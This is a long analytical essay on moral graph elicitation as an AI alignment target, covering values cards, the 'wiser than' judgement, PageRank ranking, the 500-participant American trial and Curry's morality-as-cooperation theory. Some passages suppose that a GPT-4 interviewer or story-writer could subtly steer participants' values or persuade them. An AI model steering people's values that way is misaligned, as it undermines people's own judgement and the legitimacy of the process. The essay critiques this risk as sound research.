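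Klingefjord and colleagues reply that the filter removes the political position but keeps any value behind it. Someone might oppose hierarchical organisations because she values hearing out people without power, or because she values efficiency and thinks large hierarchies are inefficient. Someone else might hold the same position because of peer pressure, in which case there is no value to record. They add that a rousing speech can more easily give people a slogan than a habit of attention, so the cards should be harder for campaigners to manipulate. They also found no correlation between how ideological a participant's first message was and the participant's later answer to the question "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?"

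This works well for slogans that people repeat without much thought, but less well for considered convictions. "Nobody should be allowed to own slaves" fits the definition of an ideological statement when an abolitionist says it, but she would be unlikely to agree that her real value was compassion and the rest was politics. The survey question doesn't settle this, because a card can express something a person cares about and still leave out what she cares about most. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that most conflicts between values are illusory, mainly because one side turns out to be a slogan or something else that isn't a value. If so, some of the agreement among participants follows from how values are defined.

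The filter makes sense for an alignment target that has to withstand political campaigns, but it limits what we can learn from the cards about whether people share a morality. Much of morality consists of demands on other people, such as that they should pay their debts, fight for the group and not steal. Such demands are central to the seven types in morality-as-cooperation, but Edelman's exclusion of standards for others removes many of them. Agreement or disagreement among values cards is therefore weak evidence about those types.

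### Whether people know what they attend to

Edelman concedes that his method requires more introspection and skill at putting things into words than recording what people choose, and that the results are much harder to verify. According to an influential view in psychology, people mostly can't observe how they choose, and make up plausible reasons afterwards.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people can accurately report what matters to them in everyday decisions. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine features, and then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. Morris and colleagues estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was .80 and .86 in two studies of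 homes and .57 for films. For homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted .44 on average. Other participants, who were paid to infer someone's weights from that person's choices, were less accurate than the person's own report. This suggests that people know something about their own choices that an observer can't work out.

However, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and the features were laid out in a table. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less accurate about social choices, where they have motives not to notice or admit what influenced them.

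Moral opinions have produced less encouraging results. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. A hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements without changing the ratings, and the researchers asked participants to explain their answers. Participants missed just over half of the reversals, and 69% of them missed at least one. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Even when they had chosen an endpoint of the scale, they missed almost a third of the reversals.

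This experiment supports Klingefjord and colleagues' distrust of stated positions and their preference for asking about past choices. It also weakens their evidence that the cards are accurate, because that evidence is mostly participants' approval of them. If people will defend a moral opinion they never expressed, they may also approve of a card that describes someone else.

### Whose words are on the card

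The Meaning Alignment Institute says its chatbot checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds" or settling on one that merely sounds good. But the model doing the check is the same one that might have suggested the value. Edelman and colleagues criticize methods that record values as free text because, in a long conversation with an AI system, it becomes hard to tell what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accept. They believe a stricter format offers some protection. The format limits what can appear on a card, but the chatbot could still have suggested a value that fits it. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell moral help from subtle manipulation as an open research question.

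People's impressions of being understood are not a reliable guide to whether a model has captured their values. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with an AI companion for a month, then showed them what a language model had inferred about their values. By the end, 13 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yet the model predicted their answers to Schwartz's questionnaire with only moderate accuracy, and tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. If GPT-4 had a similar bias as an interviewer, it would have nudged religious and conservative participants towards cards about personal choice, making their values look closer to everyone else's than they were. Researchers could test for this by having differently instructed models interview the same person and comparing the cards.

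## Calling one value wiser than another: the moral graph

An AI developer can't tell from a set of values cards alone which card to follow when two conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore ask participants which cards are wiser than others, and combine the answers into a network called a moral graph. By their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, once she learns to choose by A, she no longer needs to choose by B in that context. This can happen because A clarifies what was really important about B, or because A balances B with other things that matter.

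One scenario in the trial concerned a 10-year-old who refuses to do his homework. His mother might start by trying to instil discipline, then realise that she wanted it so that her son would feel a sense of achievement, and that his own curiosity would get him there more reliably. She could then stop attending to discipline for its own sake. Participants agreed that moving from the card *Inspiring Discipline* to *Igniting Curiosity* was a gain in wisdom.

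If someone moved on from curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment, they would have decided that a different good was important, rather than come to understand their old value better. Klingefjord and colleagues call this a shift in focus, and participants judged neither value wiser than the other.

### Taylor: showing that a change is a gain

The idea of clarifying an earlier value comes from Charles Taylor. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, he asks why people doubt that reason can settle moral disputes such as the one over abortion, where each side starts from something it finds self-evident and cannot move the other. He thinks the doubt comes from expecting an argument to prove one position correct by criteria that everybody already accepts, when it is often enough to show that moving from position X to position Y is a gain. This smaller claim leaves open whether some later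 position Z will improve on Y, and it may have no force for people who hold neither X nor Y.

Taylor describes three ways to show that a move is a gain:

- Y makes sense of the difficulties that X ran into. Followers of Aristotle looked in vain for whatever keeps a cannonball moving after it leaves the cannon, and Galileo's theory explained why they never found it.
- Y succeeds at something whose importance the holders of X have to admit but whose success they cannot explain. Taylor's example is the practical power of modern science.
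- The move itself removes an error, such as a contradiction, a confusion or a failure to notice something relevant.

The third is closest to the definition of "wiser". Taylor illustrates it with Pete, who screams at his parents and constantly feels cheated. Pete comes to see that, without quite realizing it, he had assumed the eldest child is owed more than the others. He would never have defended that principle openly, and he now rejects it. He is confident that he has grown because he can identify the confusion he has overcome.

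One such step is coming to see one's own culture as one possibility among many. Taylor calls this an "epistemic gain", meaning a gain in understanding, though he adds that people may be unhappier afterwards.

He also holds that if a change can be convincingly described as a gain, the reverse change cannot. A historian can describe the move from Aristotle to Galileo as an advance, but could not write an equally plausible account of the reverse. This suggests a test for the moral graph. A language model could write one story in which a person gains wisdom by moving from one value to another, and a second story in which the person gains wisdom by moving the other way. If participants found both stories convincing, they would be responding to the storytelling rather than to a difference in wisdom between the values.

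The sociologist Craig Calhoun, in *Morality, Identity, and Historical Explanation*, points out that Taylor says less about losses than about gains, although most of the historical changes he describes presumably involved both. A vote that somebody became wiser can also hide a loss, because it records only the overall verdict. The mother who replaces discipline with curiosity may understand her son better but also stop insisting that he finish dull tasks, which he will sometimes need to do.

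### Chang: values that contain other values

The idea of balancing comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) imagines a department choosing between two philosophers, one more original and the other with a better sense of history. The department can often say who is better overall, and Chang asks what determines how much originality matters relative to historical sense. She answers that a more comprehensive value, philosophical talent, includes both qualities and sets their relative importance.

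Chang argues that the same is true when the competing values are much further apart. In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, she describes a runner about to win a marathon who sees a stranger drowning. The runner should clearly stop. Chang infers that some more comprehensive value, which has no name, includes both saving a life and winning a race. She doesn't think the lack of a name is an objection, because two secretaries in 1950 could have agreed that one boss behaved worse than another, long before anybody had the term "sexual harassment".

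A more comprehensive value has to unify the values it contains. Someone asked to choose the best of a corkscrew, an equation and a plate of sushi, judged by usefulness, mathematical beauty and taste, would not know how to weigh these criteria against each other. They could stipulate that beauty counts ten times as much as taste, but this would only create what Chang calls a "Frankenstein" value. With a genuine value, a person can be wrong about the weights. Chang admits that she cannot explain what holds a genuine value together, and the philosopher James Okapal criticises her case in *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values*. Similarly, listing honesty and tact side by side on a values card doesn't balance them. The card has to direct attention to whatever decides when one should give way to the other.

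Taylor and Chang describe different relations between an old value and a new one. In Taylor's example, Pete abandons his assumption because it was a mistake, while the hiring department in Chang's example still cares about originality, which is part of philosophical talent. The definition of "wiser" covers both cases with the phrase "no longer needs", and the moral graph records both with the same kind of arrow, so an arrow from B to A doesn't show whether people think B was mistaken or merely incomplete. This affects what we can infer from the graph about a shared morality, because people who think B is incomplete still hold it.

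Chang is also explaining what makes a judgement correct, and she says that people can reach the right answer without thinking of the more comprehensive value. A values card, however, can contain only what somebody consciously attends to.

### From cards to arrows

Formally, a moral graph has five components, written G = (S, C, U, V, E):

- S is the set of scenarios, such as the question about homework.
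- C is the set of contexts. These are short phrases that pick out a morally important aspect of a scenario, such as "when advising someone in distress". A language model writes them.
- U is the set of users, meaning the participants.
- V is the set of values, in the form of cards with duplicates merged.
- E is the set of edges. Each edge is an arrow from one card to another that participants judged wiser in a particular context.

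The scenarios and users are the inputs, and the process produces the contexts, values and edges. After the interviews it works as follows:

1. A language model groups cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of one another.
2. For a pair of cards from the same group, GPT-4 states what both values were really about, what the second clarifies about the first, and how each attentional policy on the first card changes.
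3. From these notes it writes a short story about a person who used to choose by the first value and now chooses by the second.
4. Each participant reads three such stories, selected for their closeness to the participant's own card, and says whether the person became wiser.
5. If a majority agrees, the software draws an arrow from the first card to the second.

Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants could answer yes, no or not sure. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, lists four possible answers: the person became wiser, became less wise, moved to an unrelated or parallel concern, or the participant is unsure. It also gives a stricter rule, which discards an arrow if a substantial minority would point it the other way or if the answers are too spread out. If 51% said yes and 49% said no, a bare majority could create an arrow,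 but the stricter rule would discard it.

The stories make an unfamiliar definition easy to apply. They also include the reason for thinking the change is wise, so participants are judging GPT-4's argument for it as well as the two cards.

### Ranking the cards with PageRank

To choose the best card for a context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, a method that Google's founders devised with colleagues to rank web pages by the links between them. A card scores highly if arrows lead to it from other cards that score highly:

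score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/L(u)

N is the number of cards, and the sum covers every card u with an arrow to v. L(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, so a card divides its weight equally among the cards that participants judged wiser than it. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. A card's score is the share of time a reader would spend on it if she followed an arrow 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a card at random. From a card with no outgoing arrows, she would always jump at random.

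Suppose there are three cards. Some participants judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, so the arrows run from B to A and from A to D. On direct votes, A and D tie at one each. PageRank separates them:

- B has no incoming arrow and receives only what the random jumps bring, which comes to 0.18.
- A receives the same amount plus 85% of B's score, which makes 0.34.
- D receives the same amount plus 85% of A's score, which makes 0.47.

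D wins because the card it improves on was itself an improvement. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job. An employer could ask each person to name the best person they know for it and then follow the referrals, instead of asking everybody in the world to vote for a candidate.

However, the standard formula can also rank a card above others that participants judged wiser. Suppose participants judge a fourth card, E, wiser than A as well. The formula now divides A's weight between D and E, and the scores become 0.16 for B, 0.29 for A, and 0.28 each for D and E. A comes first, even if participants were unanimous that D and E are wiser. A developer could avoid this by choosing only among cards with no outgoing arrow.

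The scores also look more precise than the judgements behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that people can correctly judge one thing better than another even when nobody can measure how much better it is. Drawing an arrow requires only that kind of judgement. A score of 0.47 describes a card's position in the network, and it does not mean that D is 1.4 times as wise as A.

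### Whether "wiser than" carries over from step to step

PageRank treats a vote for A over B as indirect support for D over A. This makes sense only if wisdom accumulates along the chain, so that D is also wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues say they assume some transitivity of this kind. They think it holds for at least one step, but say it needs more research.

It can fail even for one person. Suppose a doctor used to break bad news by attending to the patient's feelings (B). She learns to tell the whole truth at a pace the patient can bear (A), and no longer needs B because A includes it. Later she decides that the real point of telling the truth was to let patients make their own decisions, so she gives them every fact at once (D). Each step clarifies or balances the one before. But by then her concern for feelings was only a part of A, so she dropped it when she dropped A, and she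 may now need B again. Chains of balancing values should be safe as long as each new value keeps all the parts of the old one. Chains of clarifications are riskier, because clarifying what was important about a value also means deciding which parts of it were not.

Chang's work gives another reason for caution. She thinks that each conflict has some comprehensive value, but not that the same one settles every conflict. She also argues that the facts of a situation do not determine which one applies. For example, distance from a person in danger normally weakens the duty to help, but if what matters is going beyond one's duty, distance makes helping count for more. Two arrows with the same context label could therefore rest on different views of what matters in that context, and then they would not form a chain.

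When many people vote, cycles can appear even if every voter is consistent. Suppose three people rank three ways of breaking bad news:

| Voter | Least wise | Middle | Wisest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | candour | gentleness | patience |
| Tom | gentleness | patience | candour |
| Raj | patience | candour | gentleness |

Mia and Raj judge gentleness wiser than candour. Mia and Tom judge patience wiser than gentleness. Tom and Raj judge candour wiser than patience. Each judgment has a two-to-one majority, and the arrows between the three cards form a circle. PageRank gives all three cards the same score, just as the Bradley–Terry model gives equal strengths to values that people rank in this pattern.

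Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles when a question is fundamentally about power, so that one side can win only if the other loses. Their process can't resolve such questions, and they suggest training separate models or taking an ordinary vote. But Mia, Tom and Raj are not struggling over power. Majority voting alone can produce a cycle, so a cycle doesn't show that a conflict is win-lose.

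The Meaning Alignment Institute's stricter rule for arrows would make cycles rarer. If all participants judged every pair and each arrow needed support from more than two thirds of them, a three-card cycle could form only if at least one person supported all three arrows, and so ranked the cards in a circle. In the trial, different people judged different pairs, so a cycle could form without anyone ranking the cards that way. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle, but a cycle can appear only among cards that participants compared.

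### Whether the graph escapes the problems of voting

Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging and voting on values. People often disagree because their circumstances differ, and averaging discards what a person with a family of 12 knows that a single person doesn't. People also learn, so the most popular value, or the one that bridges the most groups, will tend to reflect "the fat middle of wisdom" instead of the wisest values. They also reject markets and bargaining, because these produce agreements among only a few parties at a time. Their model is Wikipedia, where a large group works on one shared structure and ultimately approves of it.

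But each arrow is still the result of a vote. The difference is that people vote on whether one value is wiser than another. A participant who would never have thought of a value can read the case for it and agree that it improves on her own, so a value that few people hold can still win. This works only if most of those who judge the value can recognise the improvement from a story. Taylor suggests that they sometimes won't. In his third kind of argument, a person sees the error in her old view only as she makes the change, so those who have not yet made it, perhaps the majority, may see no error.

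The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The method must respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and not simply follow one person. PageRank violates the second condition in the example above, because adding E moved A ahead of D although nobody had changed their mind about A and D. If the votes were unanimous, PageRank violates the first condition too.

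Klingefjord and colleagues hope to overcome such impasses by collecting more information. They follow the economist Amartya Sen, who took Arrow's theorem to show that collective choices should rest on a broader range of information, but they leave the full argument for later work. Recording contexts helps, because two people who seem to disagree may have different situations in mind. The graph also avoids some of these problems by omitting arrows on which people disagree, because Arrow's theorem concerns complete rankings and the resulting graph is incomplete. But a developer who needs an answer where an arrow is missing will have to choose by some other method, and will face the same problems again.

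### Whose judgement a chain expresses

Suppose 60% of participants judge A wiser than B, and 60% judge D wiser than A. Both arrows have clear majorities, but as few as 20% of participants may accept both. If different people vote on the two pairs, there might be nobody who accepts both, and nobody who has compared D with B. The graph would still lead from B through A to D, and so seem to express a view that perhaps no participant holds.

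Taylor's clearest examples differ because each concerns one person's life. Pete can say that he has learned something because he remembers what he used to think. Taylor extends the idea to arguments between people, where a parent or social worker can offer Pete an account of his confusion, and Pete changes if he accepts it. Even then, the person who held the old value confirms the gain. In the trial, the people who vote on a story may never have held the first value or tried living by the second, so their answers show that a change looks wise from outside.

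Klingefjord and colleagues partly make up for this. They also showed participants a neighbouring card that others had judged wiser than theirs, and asked whether the cards were in a fair position. This checks a single arrow with somebody who holds the value at its start. To check a chain, they would need to show D to the people who wrote B and ask whether they would still need B after learning D. If most said no, the path would express their own judgement. Without that check, a long chain is a good way to find promising values, but it is not evidence that people accept the value at the end. Even if everyone judged that value to be better, their agreement would not settle whether it is.

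### What agreement on the arrows could show

If two populations drew the same arrows, they would agree on which changes of value make a person wiser. This differs from agreeing on moral types. Two populations could both value family, yet one could think parents grow wiser by moving from discipline to curiosity while the other thinks the reverse. They could also agree on the arrow even if discipline guides most people's choices in one population and curiosity does in the other. A survey of current values would then show a difference, while the graph would show that both populations consider the same change wise.

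An arrow bears most directly on the claims of shared ranking and shared application, but it supports them only within a context and often within a single moral type. For example, the cards for discipline and curiosity in raising a child both describe ways of caring for one's family. An arrow between them shows what people think good care requires, not whether family should come before group or fairness.

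The procedure makes arrows between types unlikely. The language model pairs cards that could be versions of each other, and the story has to identify something that both values were about. A man who must choose between hiding his brother from the police and being loyal to his town may find no shared purpose that one loyalty serves better than the other. Moving between them would be a shift in focus, which gets no arrow unless somebody proposes a third value that balances the two. The graph is therefore likely to have gaps at the conflicts that would best show whether people rank the types the same way.

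It is still unknown whether people in very different cultures would draw the same arrows. Taylor counts disputes between such people among the most worrying cases for moral argument. He thinks people can reason across more cultural boundaries than relativists allow, but that nobody can know in advance whether they will succeed in a given case. Researchers could measure agreement by showing people in several countries the same pairs of cards, with stories written by local people, and counting how often the majorities in different countries agree on an arrow's direction.

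## The moral graph made by 500 Americans

In autumn 2023, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans for the published trial of moral graph elicitation through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: the Christian girl's question about abortion, the parent's question about the 10-year-old who won't do his homework, or a question about which weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

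Participants then talked to the chatbot about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, judged three stories about moving from one value to another, and filled in a survey. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. Because people chose their own scenario, the match with the US population holds for the 500 as a whole but not necessarily for those who discussed abortion.

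### What the graph contains

The graph has 85 cards and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the arrows in its one small cycle when they ranked the cards. About 4% of the time, they found a conflict between two values that no third value could settle, and they left it out of the graph. In an earlier count from the same trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute had enough votes to assess 71 possible arrows and dropped only two because participants disagreed about their direction.

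Only two of the 71 arrows were contested, which is very little disagreement for such divisive topics. Random answers would have produced far more contested arrows, so the overall agreement is not an accident. The evidence for any single arrow is weaker, because 500 people with three stories each can make at most 1,500 judgements, or about 15 per arrow. If 15 people chose yes or no by tossing a coin, ten or more would say yes about 15% of the time.

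The low rate of conflict also applies only to the pairs that participants saw, which a language model had picked because one card could plausibly be a wiser version of the other. The arrows connect fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs among the 85 cards. The 4% therefore doesn't measure how often the values of two randomly chosen Americans conflict.

Along one path of arrows, participants thought it wiser for ChatGPT to help users find mentors or explore their options than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints, and wiser still to help them think critically about those viewpoints. *Faith-anchored personal growth* ranked highest among the religious cards. Under it, ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. The card ranked above *Religious Adherence*, which came from the woman who called abortion murder in her first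 message.

The institute reports that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on the values ChatGPT should use, although they disagreed about abortion itself. To confirm this, it searched the data for cases in which a Republican and a Democrat had voted for different values but both judged a third value wiser than their own choice. Such cases show that individuals from opposing parties can agree on a wiser value, but not that most Republicans and most Democrats would. The rule for drawing an arrow did not require a majority in each party.

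The agreement is also about how an AI model should give advice. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a model may differ from the best values for a person in the same situation, for example in therapy. A participant could want ChatGPT to leave the decision to the girl but expect the girl's pastor to take a stand. The participant's card would then record only what they want from a chatbot, which is a small part of their morality.

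### Six criteria for an alignment target

Klingefjord and colleagues propose six criteria for a good alignment target. The first three concern how well the target steers a model, and the other three whether the public could accept it.

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | It gives clear guidance for a particular context | A sample chat guided by the winning cards |
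| Generalizable | Its values carry over to new situations | Participants chose cards from other scenarios as often as cards from their own |
| Scalable | Its values get wiser as more people take part | A card linked to personal experience of the issue rose in the ranking |
| Robust | Outsiders find it hard to influence | Participants approved of their cards however ideological their first message was |
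| Legitimate | The people it affects recognise and endorse its values | Survey answers |
| Auditable | People can inspect it and trace a model's answers back to it | Each winning card leads back to participants' conversations |

The evidence for fine-grainedness is a demonstration in which one of the researchers played a parent whose child refuses to take Ritalin, and GPT-4 answered using cards from the graph. For comparison, Anthropic's model Claude 2.1 chose the most relevant principle from its constitution for each reply. One principle it chose was to avoid giving medical advice. The cards give more specific directions than that, but Klingefjord and colleagues report no outside ratings of the two chats.

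A larger group of people took part in a test of whether values generalize across scenarios. Each participant saw a mix of cards from their own scenario and the other two, and selected the ones they thought would be wise to apply in their own. Participants chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. If values applied only where people had first expressed them, the second figure should have been much lower.

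However, the way the software selected the cards made this result more likely. It started with the 12 most popular and the 12 newest cards, then showed the six closest in meaning to the participant's own. Someone who had discussed abortion would see a card from the January 6 scenario only if it resembled what they had said about abortion. The result could also come from cards so general that they suit almost any conversation, which would be evidence that they aren't fine-grained. A stronger test would draw cards at random and include some that participants should reject.

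To test scalability, Klingefjord and colleagues asked whether the process can find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. They treated having had or considered an abortion as relevant expertise. They used a language model to find 60 conversations in which participants mentioned this, which had produced 20 different cards. The most common card was *Informed Autonomy*, which came from 22% of the conversations, or about 13 people. As more votes came in, this card rose in the PageRank ordering but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

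The method's inventors hoped for this result, but it concerns one card on one topic. The other 47 or so conversations led to 19 other cards, and the paper does not report whether those rose too. The woman behind *Religious Adherence*, who recalled that she would once have had an abortion, seems to meet the definition of an expert, yet her card lost to another. People with experience of a problem can draw opposite lessons from it, so a ranking that favours one of their values doesn't necessarily favour expertise. Researchers could test whether it does by checking if experienced participants' cards rise more, on average, than everybody else's.

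Nobody tried to influence the graph during the trial, so the evidence for robustness is indirect. Klingefjord and colleagues limit their claim to well-meaning participants who repeat a slogan, and leave organised manipulation for later work. The case for auditability is better, because they published the conversation behind the *Religious Adherence* card. Readers can see that the card leaves out the woman's condition that it should apply only to Christians.

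### What participants approved of

In the trial's survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% gained respect for the other participants. The Meaning Alignment Institute summarizes the last figure as respect for people "across the political divide", but by its own account the question was about other participants in general.

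When participants saw their card beside neighbours that others had judged wiser or less wise, 89% agreed that its position was fair. Elsewhere in the paper, Klingefjord and colleagues say the same 89% endorsed the wiser card ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, because someone can think their card's position is fair and still prefer it to the card judged wiser. The first description fits the question that participants answered, and it doesn't show that they had changed their minds.

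Both readings measure satisfaction, so a graph that gives bad advice could still score highly. Participants had no way to check how a model would behave if it followed the cards. The institute expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have real consequences that some people dislike.

### The comparison with Collective Constitutional AI

Klingefjord and colleagues compare their method mainly with Collective Constitutional AI, which grew out of Anthropic's Constitutional AI. In Constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles, and a language model uses them to compare responses, which produces training data. The collective version takes the principles from a public consultation on Pol.is.

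Klingefjord and colleagues ran two Pol.is consultations to compare how people experienced Pol.is and moral graph elicitation. Each had 300 Americans, recruited in the same way as the main sample. One repeated the original project's request for help picking rules for a chatbot, and started with 25 of the original statements. The other asked how ChatGPT should respond to the Christian girl, and started with 25 responses from the moral graph trial. In the survey afterwards, moral graph elicitation scored higher than Pol.is on every question the researchers considered relevant, including whether people felt their submissions expressed what they cared about and whether they trusted the process.

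The second consultation is the better comparison because both groups considered the same question. But the moral graph participants had a private conversation with a chatbot that asked about their lives and wrote up their answers, whereas people on Pol.is voted on short statements. Many people would feel better represented after such an interview, however their views were used. Researchers could separate the effect of the interview from that of the graph by interviewing everybody, then asking half to vote on the finished cards and half to judge which cards are wiser. If the second group were still more satisfied, the graph would be part of the reason.

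The vagueness of the statements that win on Pol.is is also an argument against short lists of principles, but AI companies rely on such lists less than they did in 2023. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic was moving away from training Claude to follow a simple list. A new trial would need to compare the moral graph with the longer documents that have replaced such lists.

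### How much the stories influenced the votes

GPT-4 wrote every story in the trial, with instructions to make the change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues publish one example, in which the narrator moves from *Inspiring Discipline* to *Igniting Curiosity*. The narrator used to stick to routines and push for achievement but felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading that took no discipline, and the narrator concluded that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow.

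The story is one-sided, because in it discipline has only drawbacks and curiosity has only benefits. It is also about an adult's hobby, while the arrow belongs to a scenario about a boy who won't do his homework and already has something he would rather do. One could just as easily write a story about someone who dropped one hobby after another until she learned to keep to a routine and finally got good at the violin.

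Klingefjord and colleagues report no control in which participants read such a reversed story. Participants didn't approve of every change, but persuasive stories would also produce the broad agreement that the trial found.

AI-written arguments can substantially change people's opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and human persuaders argue for British policies in live text conversations. AI shifted people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had prepared for weeks and could win cash prizes. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. Their impression that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

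The comparison with the moral graph is only an analogy. Readers of a short story can't raise doubts and get answers, and most of AI's advantage in those conversations seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. But those debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points, so brief messages can be persuasive too. Participants in the moral graph trial also read one side of the case and then voted, whereas in a debate an opponent can push back.

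Participants also voted soon after reading, so some of their agreement on the moral graph might have faded later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A second vote after a few months would show how much of the agreement lasted.

Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their method is open to this kind of bias and say more work is needed to measure it. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' own conversations. That would remove invented details like the astronomy chat, although people also tend to describe their own changes of mind as improvements. The Meaning Alignment Institute hopes that a future AI far more capable than people could extend the graph while humans check its reasoning. It says this would work only if the AI could not make arbitrary changes of value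 sound good, a condition that reversed stories would test directly.

### What has followed

In its October 2023 report, the institute planned a second graph with 100 scenarios and participants from around the world, and estimated that recruiting them and running the interviews would cost $50,000. The 2024 paper says the method might work differently in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. It also says a model trained on a new, larger graph was already in preparation.

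As of December 2026, no one was known to have made a larger graph with human participants, run a trial outside the United States, trained a model on the 500 participants' graph, independently replicated the work or published a detailed critique of it. None of the posts the Meaning Alignment Institute listed between August 2023 and August 2025 has a title announcing a second graph. In 2025, Edelman and colleagues still used the American trial as their example of the method, and described the wider group of approaches it belongs to as mostly theoretical.

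The institute's next steps relied on synthetic data generated by language models. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to generate this data from the same theories of moral learning, train an open model on it and pay workers to evaluate the result. He warned that a moral graph might need to be larger than expected before it improved on existing methods. In his final report on the grant, he said only that the project had found other funding. On a separate project page, the Meaning Alignment Institute lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as funded and in progress.

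The Meaning Alignment Institute released a model, *WiseLLama-8B*, in 2024. According to its page, the team started from a small open model, Llama 3.1, and collected and generated harmful, emotionally heavy and exploratory questions. For each question, they used a language model to identify what would be wise to attend to in the user's situation and to write an answer based on that. The trained model marks parts of its answers with the attentional policies they are meant to reflect, so that users can see them. The page describes the training data as synthetic, does not mention the American participants, and says that no paper accompanies the model.

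*WiseLLama-8B* therefore tests the card format, but not whether ordinary people's judgements about wisdom make a good alignment target, because the page describes no such judgements in the training data. A synthetic graph also wouldn't show what people share, since its arrows would record what a language model rated as wise.

A useful replication could reuse existing material, because the Meaning Alignment Institute has published the graph, the data behind it and the prompts that produced the stories. Another team could add reversed stories for the existing cards and show each version to half of the participants.

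## Seven types of cooperation and the morals derived from them

Curry derives his list of values from the problems people face in living together, whereas moral graph elicitation started without a list and collected whatever participants cared about.

### The argument

Curry (2004), in *Morality as Natural History*, his doctoral thesis, presented an early version of the theory as an update of Hume, who had traced morality to passions that serve the common good. In its current form, the argument has five steps:

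1. Social life keeps posing non-zero-sum problems, in which everyone can do better by coordinating.
2. Natural selection has given humans dispositions that help to solve these problems, and culture has added rules and institutions.
3. These solutions are what people call morality.
4. The problems are of several kinds, with different solutions.
5. So there are as many types of morality as there are types of cooperation.

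The first two steps rest on biology. According to *Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019), our ancestors have lived in social groups for 50 million years and have hunted and gathered together for two million. Many other animals care for relatives, trade favours and settle disputes without fighting. Curry argues that humans should have similar dispositions unless natural selection removed them from the human line, and he knows of no explanation of how it could have.

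The argument depends most on step 3, because it identifies morality with the solutions rather than claiming only that morality helps people to cooperate. Under this definition, avoiding predators and choosing a good place to live don't count as moral, because they help people survive but don't involve cooperation. Step 5 likewise implies that conduct with no link to a particular kind of cooperation will not form a moral type of its own.

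Curry and colleagues derive these virtues and vices:

| Type | Problem | Virtues | Vices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Helping genetic relatives | Duty of care, special obligations to kin | Neglect, incest |
| Group | Coordinating with others | Loyalty, unity, solidarity, conformity | Betrayal, treason |
| Reciprocity | Exchanges that cheats can exploit | Reciprocity, trustworthiness, forgiveness | Cheating, ingratitude |
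| Heroism | Conflict: showing strength | Bravery, fortitude, largesse | Cowardice, miserliness |
| Deference | Conflict: yielding to strength | Respect, obedience, humility | Disrespect, hubris |
| Fairness | Conflict over something divisible | Fairness, impartiality, equality | Unfairness, favouritism |
| Property | Conflict: recognising who had it first | Respect for property | Theft, trespass |

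Each type is based on a mathematical model. In evolutionary game theory, a strategy is a rule of behaviour that an animal inherits or learns, and the payoffs usually represent reproductive success. A strategy is stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, nobody can do better by following another. Curry calls his models "toy games" because they distinguish kinds of cooperation without measuring real costs and benefits, so any numbers in them are only illustrations.

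### Family: helping copies of one's own genes

A gene can spread by making its carrier help relatives, since they may carry copies of it. The biologist William Hamilton worked out in the 1960s when this pays:

r × B > C

C is what the helper loses, B is what the relative gains, and r is the chance that the relative has inherited the same gene. That chance is 1/2 for a child or full sibling, 1/4 for a niece or grandchild, and 1/8 for a first cousin. Suppose the giver loses 2 units by sharing food and the recipient gains 5. Selection favors helping a full sister, because half of 5 is 2.5, which is more than 2, but not a niece, because a quarter of 5 is 1.25. A first cousin would have to gain more than 16 units.

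The benefit must also be more than 1/r times the cost, so two equally hungry sisters gain nothing by passing food back and forth. This is one reason help tends to go from parents to children, who have more of their reproductive lives ahead of them.

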